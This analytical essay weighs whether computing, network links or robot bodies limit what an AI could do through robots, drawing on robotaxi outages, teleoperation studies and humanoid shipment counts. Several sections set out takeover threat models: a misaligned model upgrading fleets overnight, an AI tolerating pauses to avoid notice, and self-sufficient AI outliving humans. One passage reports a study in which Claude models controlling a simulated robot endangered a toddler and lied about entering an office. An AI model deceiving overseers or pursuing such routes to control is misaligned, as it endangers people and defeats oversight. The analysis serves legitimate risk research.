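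Most action models since then have been smaller. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which also runs off the robot, has 5 billion parameters. A model of that size would fit in Thor's memory many times over, so the company's decision to run it off the robot is not evidence that it was too large to run onboard. The company may have used a server for speed, or because a server is convenient in a laboratory.

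Although Google DeepMind has an onboard version of Gemini Robotics, Chiam and colleagues expect both the company and Nvidia to favour the cloud for heavy models and keep a small model on the robot for control and safety.

Dream Labs, a start-up founded by the team behind DreamZero, now sells remote control of robots to the public. Its world action model, Dream-1, costs from $3 an hour, according to the company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026). The customer's software sends an observation over the internet and gets back an action. The company says Dream-1 can operate many kinds of two-armed robot with simple grippers without training data from that robot, and that a capable pair of arms now costs about $2,000. Testers in Paris, Singapore, Jakarta and elsewhere have used it to stack cups, sort sweets and fold a box.

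One of the robots was a PR2, a research machine that came out 18 years ago. Its designers could not have planned for a model like Dream-1 or given the robot a computer able to run one. This is very direct evidence that an old onboard computer need not limit what a robot can do. How well Dream-1 performs is harder to judge, because the company selected some of the clips and plays them at three to eight times normal speed.

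### General AI models as robot operators

Dream-1 and RT-2 learned from robot data. A misaligned AI would probably be a general model, and the cloud argument becomes more worrying if such a model can operate robots without learning from robot data.

In an August 2025 experiment called Project Fetch, Anthropic asked employees who were not roboticists to program a robot dog. A team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 did much better than a team without it, but the model could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 had completed every task the human teams had managed, without human help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

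Opus 4.7 did much of this by writing software. InternetUA's *Claude перевершив людей у керуванні робопсом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists a program for manual control, a system for tracking the dog's path and an object detector. The model failed to nudge a ball accurately to a chosen spot, which takes quick physical feedback. Its successes suggest another way to avoid relying on the network, since a program written by a remote model can keep running on the robot after the model stops sending instructions.

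Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried the opposite approach and had general models choose every movement. In their simulated tests, the model received three camera views and the positions of the robot's arms, and replied with the next position for each gripper. Ordinary path-planning software, rather than a trained motor model, then worked out how the joints should get there. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 per cent under the same conditions.

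Astra's lead over the best specialised policy, DM0.5, came entirely from certain kinds of task:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra solved equations with blocks in 40 per cent of attempts, while no specialised policy reached 5 per cent. It failed every attempt to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59 per cent of the time. It also missed objects on a moving conveyor and knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. The comparison favoured Astra somewhat, because the general models received written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring stages, and the specialised policies did not.

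The simulation did not test whether Astra could keep up with a real room. Williams reports that Astra stops for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is far too long for most robot work. A network round trip of 100 milliseconds would add little to that delay. In a pilot study described in *VICTR* (2026), Astra sent movements lasting one to three seconds, waited for new images and then planned the next ones. *VICTR* concludes that Astra is already a capable planner for manipulation but that "physical execution remains the bottleneck".

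These results favour the modest version of the argument. A remote general model is strong at the part that tolerates delay but weak at precise, fast movement, where small trained models are better. Huang and colleagues combined Astra with a motor model that fits on Thor, and the combination did far better on new sequences than either did alone. This is the arrangement that should work if the cloud argument is right.

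Roboticists disagree about whether the division will last. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might come to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes, and expected robots to keep a small local model in case the internet connection fails. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of GPT-6 as a robot operator, cites earlier work in which Claude's performance depended strongly on the software engineers used to connect it to the robot. A low score may therefore reflect poor software more than a lack of ability in the model.

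### What a remote model adds to a threat

The cloud argument undercuts RAND's claim that processing power limits physical AI threats, but it doesn't remove the limits set by a robot's arms, sensors and motors. While a robot is connected and accepts outside commands, it is effectively as intelligent as the best model with access to it.

The lag between frontier models and models that fit on a robot also disappears during that time. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Astra, the same simulated arms went from almost complete failure to first place on the leaderboard. A company that runs thousands of robots from one data centre could upgrade them all the same way overnight, and if the new model were misaligned, they would all have the same problem at once.

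The model would still need access to the robots. A model that operates robots as a service already has it, because the robots' owners have asked it to receive the camera images and send movement commands. Access to other robots would require stolen permission or a security failure, as in RAND's scenarios. Differences between machines have been another obstacle, but developers are working to remove it for legitimate reasons. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants AI agents to control lab machines and robots* describes a shared system, which Anthropic presented in September 2026, for letting AI agents operate many kinds of physical equipment.

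A general model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written questions and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe and honest answers in writing. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The situations were chosen to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Many of the failures came from misunderstanding the surroundings, which would also hinder a model with harmful goals.

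Computing power also remains a limit, but in the data centre. At seven robots per GPU, controlling ten robots with a model like DreamZero would take two GPUs, which anyone can rent. Controlling a million at once would take about 143,000. Smaller action models would lower that number, as would running the action model on the robot and calling the remote planner only every few seconds. To direct that many robots, an AI would need lasting control of a large computing facility as well as the robots.

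## The case that the communication link is the limit

Moving a robot's computation to the cloud replaces a computing limit with dependence on a network that the robot's maker rarely owns. That dependence is easy to underestimate because engineers often quote average delays. A connection that is fast on average can still be too unreliable for a robot if a few replies arrive very late or the signal drops in one corridor.

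Sunday, a start-up that makes a household robot called Memo, had planned to run the robot's policy in the cloud. After two days of testing in people's homes, network jitter had reportedly become one of the main causes of failure, and the company moved the policy onto the robot.

Sunday's robot Memo should have been easy to run from the cloud, because a late reply would make it pause rather than fall over. Sunday says Memo stays upright without power, unlike a humanoid that has to keep balancing, and does most tasks at half a person's natural pace.

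With its latest model, ACT-2, Memo folded 778 of 785 garments in homes it had never seen, a success rate of 99.1 per cent. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), which reports this result, does not mention the move from the cloud or give a success rate for the cloud version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Still, a success rate that high leaves very little room for network trouble. The median fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds. Suppose a robot needs one reply a second from a remote model, or 133 for the median fold, and each reply has the same independent chance p of arriving too late. The chance of at least one late reply during that fold is then 1 − (1 − p)^133.

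| Replies that arrive too late | Folds with at least one late reply |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 15,000 | 0.9% |

A network that delivers 99 per cent of replies on time would interrupt three folds in four. Most interruptions would only delay the fold. But if every late reply ruined a fold, just one late reply in every 15,000 would cause as many failures as Memo had from all causes. Late replies on real networks tend to come in bursts, so they would spoil fewer folds than the table suggests, but each stall would last longer.

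Moving the model onboard can also reduce the robot's success rate. Google DeepMind (2025) compared its full Gemini Robotics model with its onboard version after adapting both to seven dexterous tasks, such as zipping a lunch box. The full model's average success rate was 0.8, and the onboard model's was about 0.68. Sunday could avoid the network because a model that fits on Memo folds laundry very well. A robot that needs a frontier planner for unfamiliar work doesn't have that option yet.

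### Slow replies and average delays

A connection with a lower average delay can still stop a robot more often. For example, one hypothetical connection always takes 150 milliseconds. Another takes 40 milliseconds for 99 out of every 100 messages and two seconds for the other one, so its average is only about 60 milliseconds. A robot with one second of stored movement would never stop on the first connection, but would stop once in every hundred messages on the second.

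For this reason Chiam and colleagues judge a robot's connection by its 99th-percentile latency, the delay that only one reply in a hundred exceeds. They call jitter "the biggest enemy". One source of jitter is the handover, when a moving robot switches from one Wi-Fi access point to another or from Wi-Fi to 5G. A handover can use up all the time allowed for a reply, even if the signal is good before and after it.

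The recommended safeguards all need some computing on the robot. A latency watchdog detects when replies become too slow. A heartbeat is a regular signal between robot and server, and if it stops for long enough, the robot treats the link as dead. A staleness bound makes the robot reject any action that the server computed from an image that is too old. When one of these safeguards is triggered, a simple controller on the robot has to take over. These measures prevent a late command from doing damage, but they don't replace the intelligence the server was providing.

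### Places without a usable signal

Some failures depend on where the robot is. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, studied a mobile robot that gets its next destination from a cloud model while still driving to the current one. The robot needs a good signal both where it sends the request and where it is when the answer is ready. If the model takes five seconds and the robot drives at one metre a second, those two places are five metres apart, possibly with a wall between them.

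The robot has to leave time for the whole round trip, plus a margin in case the model is slow, and the upload can slow down very suddenly as the robot moves. In the model that Liu and colleagues use, the share of data packets that the network loses follows an S-shaped curve:

share lost = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(κ × (signal − threshold)))

Here the signal is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and κ sets how steep the curve is. If κ is 1, a robot three decibels above the threshold loses about 5 per cent of its packets, and a robot three decibels below it loses about 95 per cent. Indoors, moving a few steps can take a robot from one level to the other, and a faster server does not reduce the packet loss.

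Liu and colleagues had the robot plan its route using a map of signal strength. It chose a good spot to send its next request, then avoided areas with weak signal until the answer arrived. In a simulated building based on measured Wi-Fi signals, this method completed more tasks and had fewer failed requests than the alternatives. It also sent fewer requests than a robot that sent them at regular intervals. However, the robot needs the signal map in advance, and it would not have one for a building it had never entered.

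### Robotaxis that lost their remote help

A late reply or a dead spot affects one robot at a time, but when many robots depend on the same server, network or support staff, one fault can stop them all. Robotaxis are the best-documented examples, although they rely on outside help far less than a cloud-controlled robot would, because their driving software runs in the car. The link connects the car to a centre where staff can guide it in unclear situations or send someone to fetch it.

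On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where the robotaxi company Waymo operates. It began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and some 21,000 residents still had no power the next morning. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the cars responded. They treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so their own driving software mostly kept working. But the requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer, adding to the traffic jams.

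Waymo then paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in groups. Service resumed the next day. The company told Fortune (2025) that most trips under way had reached their destinations.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the company had lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. A small shortage of capacity can cause long waits. Suppose a centre can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 1,500 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

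The power cut had also knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. So the same event increased the cars' need for help and damaged the network they used to request it. This is a problem for the argument that planning can move to the cloud because it tolerates delay. Each car could have waited a few seconds for an answer without harm, but not through a long queue or a network outage.

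A large AI model in place of the staff might have cleared the queue, since a data centre can answer many requests at once, but it could not have reached a car without a signal. Even with the model and a signal, some cars would have been stuck because stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, a problem discussed in a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy. To clear such a jam, someone has to move the cars in the right order, which is hard for a support system that handles each car separately.

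Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In effect, this moved some of the decision-making from the support centre to the cars.

### The Wuhan stoppage

A larger failure happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Reuters (2026) cited a traffic police officer who said at least 100 had stopped. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan (Tech Brew, 2026), so much of the fleet may have been unaffected.

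Gioino (2026) reported that some of the cars stopped on elevated roads and that passengers were stuck in them for up to two hours. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) mentions at least three accidents. Police reported no injuries.

One passenger interviewed for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) stayed in the car because of the fast traffic beside it, although the doors still opened. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), another passenger describes pressing the emergency button and reaching an agent within seconds. The agent also said that the network had failed.

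The evidence that a lost link stopped the cars is good but not conclusive. The police mentioned only a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a driving software fault, because so many cars stopped together. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states this cause as fact but cites no official finding. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained what went wrong.

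If Zhu is right, the cars did what their designers intended. A self-driving car that can't continue safely carries out a "minimal risk" manoeuvre, which in Wuhan meant stopping where it was. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), citing Chinese coverage, reports that while this may be sensible for one car, dozens stopping at once create a new danger for the city's traffic. Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over, which they would have had to do with their own computers.

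Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day, and the disruption lasted far longer than the fault. Riders in some outlying districts could call cars again in August. In late November, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that the company was running road tests to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

China has since responded with rules that make such cars less dependent on their links. A mandatory safety standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*. As Internet Info Agency (2026) describes it, a driverless car must manage risks by itself and may not rely on remote help for the driving. In the version iFeng describes, the car's own system must respond reasonably if communication becomes unstable or remote help fails. The law firm Sidley's summary of an earlier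 draft, *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), adds that remote staff could still assist after a collision or malfunction.

These rules should make robotaxis safer, but they also make the communication link less of a limit on what an AI could do with the cars. If a car can drive well without a connection, whoever controls its software can also do more with it when the connection is lost.

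### Boats, vacuum cleaners and a talking robot

The harm from a lost link depends on what the machine can do alone and on where it stops. In August 2025, an outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service, reportedly cut the US Navy off from about two dozen uncrewed boats it was testing off California. The boats drifted for almost an hour. A boat drifting in open water is much less of a problem than a car stopped on a motorway, but the test could not continue.

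Consumer robots show the same range. On 25 November 2020, a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing to other companies, disrupted many online services for most of a day, including the phone app for iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners. Owners could still start a Roomba with the button on top, because the robot navigates with its own computer.

Moxie, a talking robot for children, could do much less without the cloud. It used a language model there to hold conversations. When its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing, it warned owners that Moxie would lose its main functions. This was because nobody would be paying for the servers, even though the network still worked.

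### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Most small drones in the war in Ukraine began as remotely piloted aircraft, sending video to the pilot and receiving commands by radio. Both armies jam these radio links heavily, and a drone that loses contact with its pilot usually fails in its task.

Both sides have adapted in two ways. Some drones now unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the signal in the fibre, but the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Other drones carry software that can hold a course or follow an object after the radio link fails. This software needs only a small computer because it handles a short, narrow part of the flight and leaves the wider decisions to the pilot.

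A drone pilot controls the machine from a distance, as an AI model in a data centre would. The war confirms that a radio link can be the binding constraint on a remotely controlled machine, at least when an opponent works hard to cut it. It also shows that the constraint can shift to the drone's own computer when the final part of a flight runs onboard. A fibre-optic link keeps the remote pilot's full judgement but ties the machine to a cable, which would suit few of the jobs that people want humanoids or cars to do.

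### Surgery over long distances

Long-distance surgery is the best counter-example, because it demands precise movement and surgeons have done it successfully over a network. On 7 September 2001, Jacques Marescaux and his colleagues, operating from New York, used a remotely controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The average delay between the surgeon's movement and its appearance on the screen was 155 milliseconds, and the operation took 54 minutes.

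A regular service followed in Canada. From 2003, Mehran Anvari in Hamilton, Ontario, operated with the local surgeons on patients in North Bay, about 400 kilometres away. The delay was 135 to 140 milliseconds. Anvari's team reported 21 operations, with no serious complications during surgery and no switches from keyhole to open surgery.

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in China, published in the *BMJ* in 2026. It assigned 72 patients who needed prostate or kidney operations to either a remote surgeon or a local one. Remote surgery, at distances of 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres, was about as successful as local surgery. Average network delays were only 20 to 48 milliseconds.

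These results show that delicate work is possible despite distance and moderate delay. A surgeon can adapt to a steady delay of 150 milliseconds by moving more slowly and waiting to see the effect of each movement. But the links were much better than those most robots use. Marescaux's team had a reserved optical-fibre connection across the Atlantic, and the Canadian service ran over a private network that gave its data priority. Both ends stayed in one place, so there were no handovers or dead spots. A surgical team also stood beside the patient, ready to take over if the connection failed.

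A company could afford such a link for a factory full of robots, which also stay in one building, but providing one for thousands of machines that move around a city would be much harder. So telesurgery is mainly evidence against the objection about average delay. It has little bearing on coverage gaps or on faults that stop a whole fleet.

### Pausing, and a second link

People who favour the cloud also reply that many tasks can wait. A robot folding laundry or stacking crates can stop when the link fails and carry on later. If it is offline 1 per cent of the time, it should lose little more than 1 per cent of its output.

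That is true of rare, long outages but not of frequent, short ones. One per cent of a day is about 14 minutes. Suppose the robot needs a minute after each interruption to look around and work out where it is. It then loses 15 minutes to a single 14-minute outage. If the same 14 minutes are spread over 100 interruptions of about nine seconds, it loses 114 minutes, or 8 per cent of the day. This is one reason jitter can be worse for a robot than an occasional blackout.

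How much a pause matters also depends on who is using the robots. Waymo and Baidu had to stop their services because a taxi company can't accept stranded passengers and blocked roads. A misaligned AI using robots for its own ends might tolerate both, and could accept losing some machines. A pause that gave people time to notice what was happening would be a bigger problem for it. The robotaxi failures therefore show how reliable a link must be for a commercial service, and some harmful uses would work with a less reliable one.

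Operators can also give a robot a second link, such as 5G alongside Wi-Fi. If each link is down for 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down for only 0.01 per cent of the time, or 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each link's downtime has a cause that affects both, such as a power cut, the robot loses both links for about 0.11 per cent of the time, or more than nine hours a year. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause, so a third link exposed to the same cause would hardly help. A second link would also not have helped Moxie, because its servers were being shut down.

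A backup link is most useful when the robot needs little from it. If the action model runs in the cloud, the link must carry a steady stream of camera images and return every reply on time. If only the planner is remote, one compressed image of 50 kilobytes may be enough for the next decision. A poor connection of 100 kilobits a second could send that image in four seconds, while the robot continues its current step. A remote planner can therefore work over links that are too poor for a remote action model, provided that the motor skills fit on the robot.

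## The case that robot bodies are the limit

A robot with a perfect connection to an unlimited intelligence can still do only what its body allows. It cannot lift more than its motors can bear, react to a touch its sensors cannot detect, or keep working once its battery is flat. An AI acting in a thousand places at once would also need a thousand machines. If bodies are the limit, moving a robot's computing to a data centre changes little, because better decisions soon stop producing better results.

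Humanoid robots are not very useful yet, and the cause could be "bad bodies" or "bad brains", as Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR put it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra suspects the brains. Lee thinks today's robots also fall far short of the human body in handling objects, energy use, reliability and repair costs.

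### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, can show whether the robot is limited by its body or its intelligence. A skilled person takes over from the robot's AI and tries a task that people do easily by hand. If the operator fails or takes much longer than by hand, the fault lies in the robot's body, its sensors, or the interface through which the operator sees and steers, rather than in a lack of intelligence.

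Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) timed ten household tasks in this way in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*. Operators controlled two robot arms, which had simple grippers for four of the tasks and five-fingered hands for the other six. They did each task 40 times with each of four interfaces, and people did it 40 times with their bare hands. In the best interface, the operator moved a pair of 3D-printed arms and the robot copied their movements. The printed arms resisted when a learned model predicted that a movement would lead to failure. The slowest interface used virtual reality. The table gives average times for six of the tasks and success rates for all ten.

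| Task | Bare hands | Best interface | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pen from a holder, uncap it and put it down | 7 s | 31 s | 52 s |
| Scoop rice into a cup | 11 s | 41 s | 74 s |
| Pour water | 12 s | 78 s | 104 s |
| Pass a cup from one hand to the other | 8 s | 60 s | 98 s |
| Fold a towel | 22 s | 157 s | 234 s |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 s | 174 s | 328 s |
| Success rate, all ten tasks | 99% | 98.5% | 77% |

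With the best interface, the robot took roughly four to nine times as long as a person using bare hands but succeeded almost as often. However, tasks that the hardware clearly could not do would not have been included in the test, and none of the tasks tested required the robot to walk, crawl or lift more than a few kilograms.

Comparisons between working by hand and working through a robot usually change the tool as well as the controls, since a robot gripper works differently from a hand. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026) kept the tool the same. Sixteen people guided a surgical instrument to five targets inside a simulated eye, both by hand and through a robot that held the same instrument. In the main trials, everyone reached all five targets both ways. By the fourth attempt, the median time was 37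 seconds by hand and 111 seconds with the robot.

Hoxha and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the robot's joints, which lose accuracy above 1.5 degrees a second. Participants turned the instrument by hand at up to 14.4 degrees a second. But the robot's two turning joints were at their speed limit for only about 6 and 12 per cent of the time, and for 40 per cent of each trial the operator was neither aiming the instrument nor inserting it. The difference was also still shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt, so some of it came from unfamiliar controls.

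### What a poor interface hides

An awkward interface can make a capable robot look clumsy. In the household tasks, the same arms took 1.3 to 2.4 times as long with virtual reality as with the best interface. *AhaRobot* (2025) reports that operators succeeded every time at one task with an interface built for the robot, but only 44.4 per cent of the time with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that the user pushes and twists. They lost their sense of direction when they switched between the cameras on the robot's head and wrist.

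The software between the operator and the motors also matters. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), robot hands given identical commands succeeded at different rates under different control software.

In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), fifteen volunteers guided a scan from a distance, sometimes through a robot arm and sometimes through another person who followed their directions. Average completion times differed by only 1.8 per cent. The human follower pressed more steadily but was no faster, so the robot's body probably did not determine the speed of the scan.

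If an operator succeeds at a task, the body must be capable of it, but an operator's failure doesn't prove the body incapable, because a better interface or an AI might succeed with the same body. An AI needs no headset or joystick, because it can read the robot's joints and cameras directly. In simulated tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, whether the same arms succeeded at a task often depended on which model controlled them. This supports Cotra's view that brains have been the tighter limit, at least in simulation.

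### How many robots there are

Even capable bodies are of little use to an AI if few exist. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put humanoid shipments in the first half of the year at more than 22,000. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint has since counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

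Other counts differ. For the first half, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists a worldwide estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. The difference hardly matters on the scale of an economy, because the world has around 3.5 billion workers. Even 100,000 humanoids would be one for every 35,000 workers.

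Few of these robots do ordinary work. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, estimates that more than 85 per cent of the humanoids deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours. According to Counterpoint's figures, manufacturing and warehousing together accounted for 18 per cent of shipments, or about 4,000 robots, in the first half of 2026.

Other machines are far more numerous. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The figures for vehicles and drones below are older and rougher.

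| Machine | Number | What it does well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Over 38,000 shipped, January to September 2026 | Moves and handles objects in places built for people | Skilled hands, endurance |
| Industrial robot | 5 million in use, 2025 | Repeats precise or heavy movements | The ability to leave its station |
| Connected vehicle | Nearly 200 million, 2023 | Carries heavy loads at speed | Hands, and in most cases any self-driving system |
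| Small drone | About 2 million made in Ukraine alone, 2024 | Reaches places quickly by air | Lifting power, more than a short flight time |

Adding these numbers together would be misleading, because intelligence cannot turn one kind of machine into another. IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* cites a definition of an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves in three or more axes. The definition does not require legs or wheels, and most such robots stay bolted to a factory floor. A better model might let a welding arm weld unfamiliar parts, but somebody would still have to bring it the parts. Lee thinks most factories have little reason to buy humanoids, because a simpler machine can do 90 per cent of a job more cheaply if a person sets the box of parts beside it.

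### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, set out the best-known case against robot hands in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. Companies train humanoids mostly on video and recorded movements, which contain no touch data, and robots lack the sensors to record it. Brooks concludes that more training of this kind will not make today's humanoids dexterous, however much investors spend on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

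A demonstration by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson supports the premise about touch. A volunteer could take a match from a box and light it within seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, the same task took her several times as long, although her eyes, muscles and intelligence were unchanged.

Robot experiments also suggest that delicate work depends on force feedback. Zhou and colleagues found that interfaces without it often triggered emergency stops, because operators could not feel when the arms hit something. Simple grasping needs less feedback. With the hand described in *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026), an operator using sight alone managed each of ten kinds of grasp at least 80 per cent of the time. A grasp counted as a success if the object stayed put while the hand turned by 90 degrees, which is much easier than lighting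 a match.

One reply to Brooks is that a robot does not need a human sense of touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, compared robot hands to self-driving cars, which make up for weak cameras with lidar and radar. A robot also does not need humanlike hands. The robot in *SwapBot* (2026) changes tools to suit the job and shows its operator what its touch sensors detect. Twelve people worked faster and succeeded more often with it than with a general-purpose interface. Lee, a sceptic, grants that cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines "to have bigger knobs".

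Brooks does not rule out useful robots either. He expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. His argument covers how soon current designs will become skilful and leaves open what a different machine could do.

### Batteries, repairs and motors

A robot that matched a human hand for an hour would still be a poor worker if it then needed a technician. Lee says a typical prototype runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He bases this on his reporting and gives no measurements. His example is Starship, whose small delivery robots drive along pavements. They already seemed to work well when he saw them six years before the debate, and the company has grown a good deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee attributes this to some mix of reliability,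 repairs, human upkeep and thin profits.

The repair problem is worse if robots do manual work more slowly than humans. Suppose that a robot breaks down after every 40 hours of work and that a human technician takes four hours to fix it. If robots did the repairs at a sixth of human speed, each repair would take 24 hours, so they would spend 60 per cent of their working time repairing one another. At a tenth of human speed, repairs would take up all of it. Such a fleet could be profitable as long as human technicians maintained it, but could stop functioning if it had to maintain itself.

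Long hours can partly offset slowness. A robot that takes six times as long as a person but never stops does four hours of human work a day, or two if it spends half its time charging.

Makers of humanoids also need actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints. The Optimus humanoid that Tesla presented in 2022 had 28, not counting those in its hands, so building a million a year would take 28 million actuators. Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, which at six joints each comes to 3.6 million powered joints. The humanoids would need nearly eight times as many, although most would be smaller. Many of these motors use rare-earth magnets, which come mainly from China. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on the magnets were affecting Optimus.

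Robot prices may not fall as computer prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that chips became cheaper as they shrank, while a robot has to stay big and strong enough to move real loads. Brooks guesses that today's robots are at most four times larger than they need to be, which would allow a fourfold fall in price. That estimate leaves out savings from mass production, which can be large even when a product stays the same size.

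### Harm takes fewer machines than independence

These shortcomings matter much more for some threats than for others. An AI that meant to injure people could use a machine that was clumsy, slow to repair and low on battery, and a car can be dangerous without fingers. In 1979, long before robots used language models, an industrial robot's arm struck and killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. Larger harms require more machines, and the nationwide attack in RAND's worst case would require a great many, but none of them would have to work for years or repair the others.

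The largest threat is an AI that can do without people, which would require far better robot bodies. Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it controls enough mines, factories, power stations and robots to keep running and expanding even if every human died. She thinks an AI would have to reach this point before it could wipe out humanity and survive. An AI that killed the people who maintain its power supply would soon lose its computers. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of workers.

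Cotra puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Lee puts it at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They disagree partly about rare and scattered jobs. If a robot can do 99 per cent of the work in a Chilean mine, someone still has to be in Chile for the remaining 1 per cent, and the same is true of work on telephone poles, in crawl spaces and in forests worldwide. Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on those skills, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

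### The industrial explosion

If robots could do every job, including building robots, their numbers might grow very quickly. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes how this could happen. AI would first direct human workers, which the essay suggests could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers in factories that build more robots and factories. Much later, tiny self-copying machines might speed up growth again.

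Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* discusses a later estimate of how long an economy would take to build a second copy of its own equipment if labour cost nothing. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the steel, electricity and machinery that truck makers buy. It comes to about a year, even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation.

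Critics have questioned the upper limit on speed. One reader, in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, argued that a factory running on solar power could not double as quickly as the authors suggest, because it takes energy to make the panels. A simple calculation shows how this limit works. If a panel takes T years to produce the energy that went into making it, and all its output goes into making more panels, then:

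shortest doubling time = T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × T

For modern panels T is very roughly one year, so the shortest doubling time is about eight months. It would be longer in practice, since the factory also has to power everything else. Solar power could therefore just about support annual doubling, but not doubling every few weeks.

A more basic problem is that the estimate assumes labour costs nothing, which requires robots that can already do every job, including repairs. Brooks and Lee dispute whether such robots are close. The estimate covers how fast growth might be after robots replace workers, but not when that will happen.

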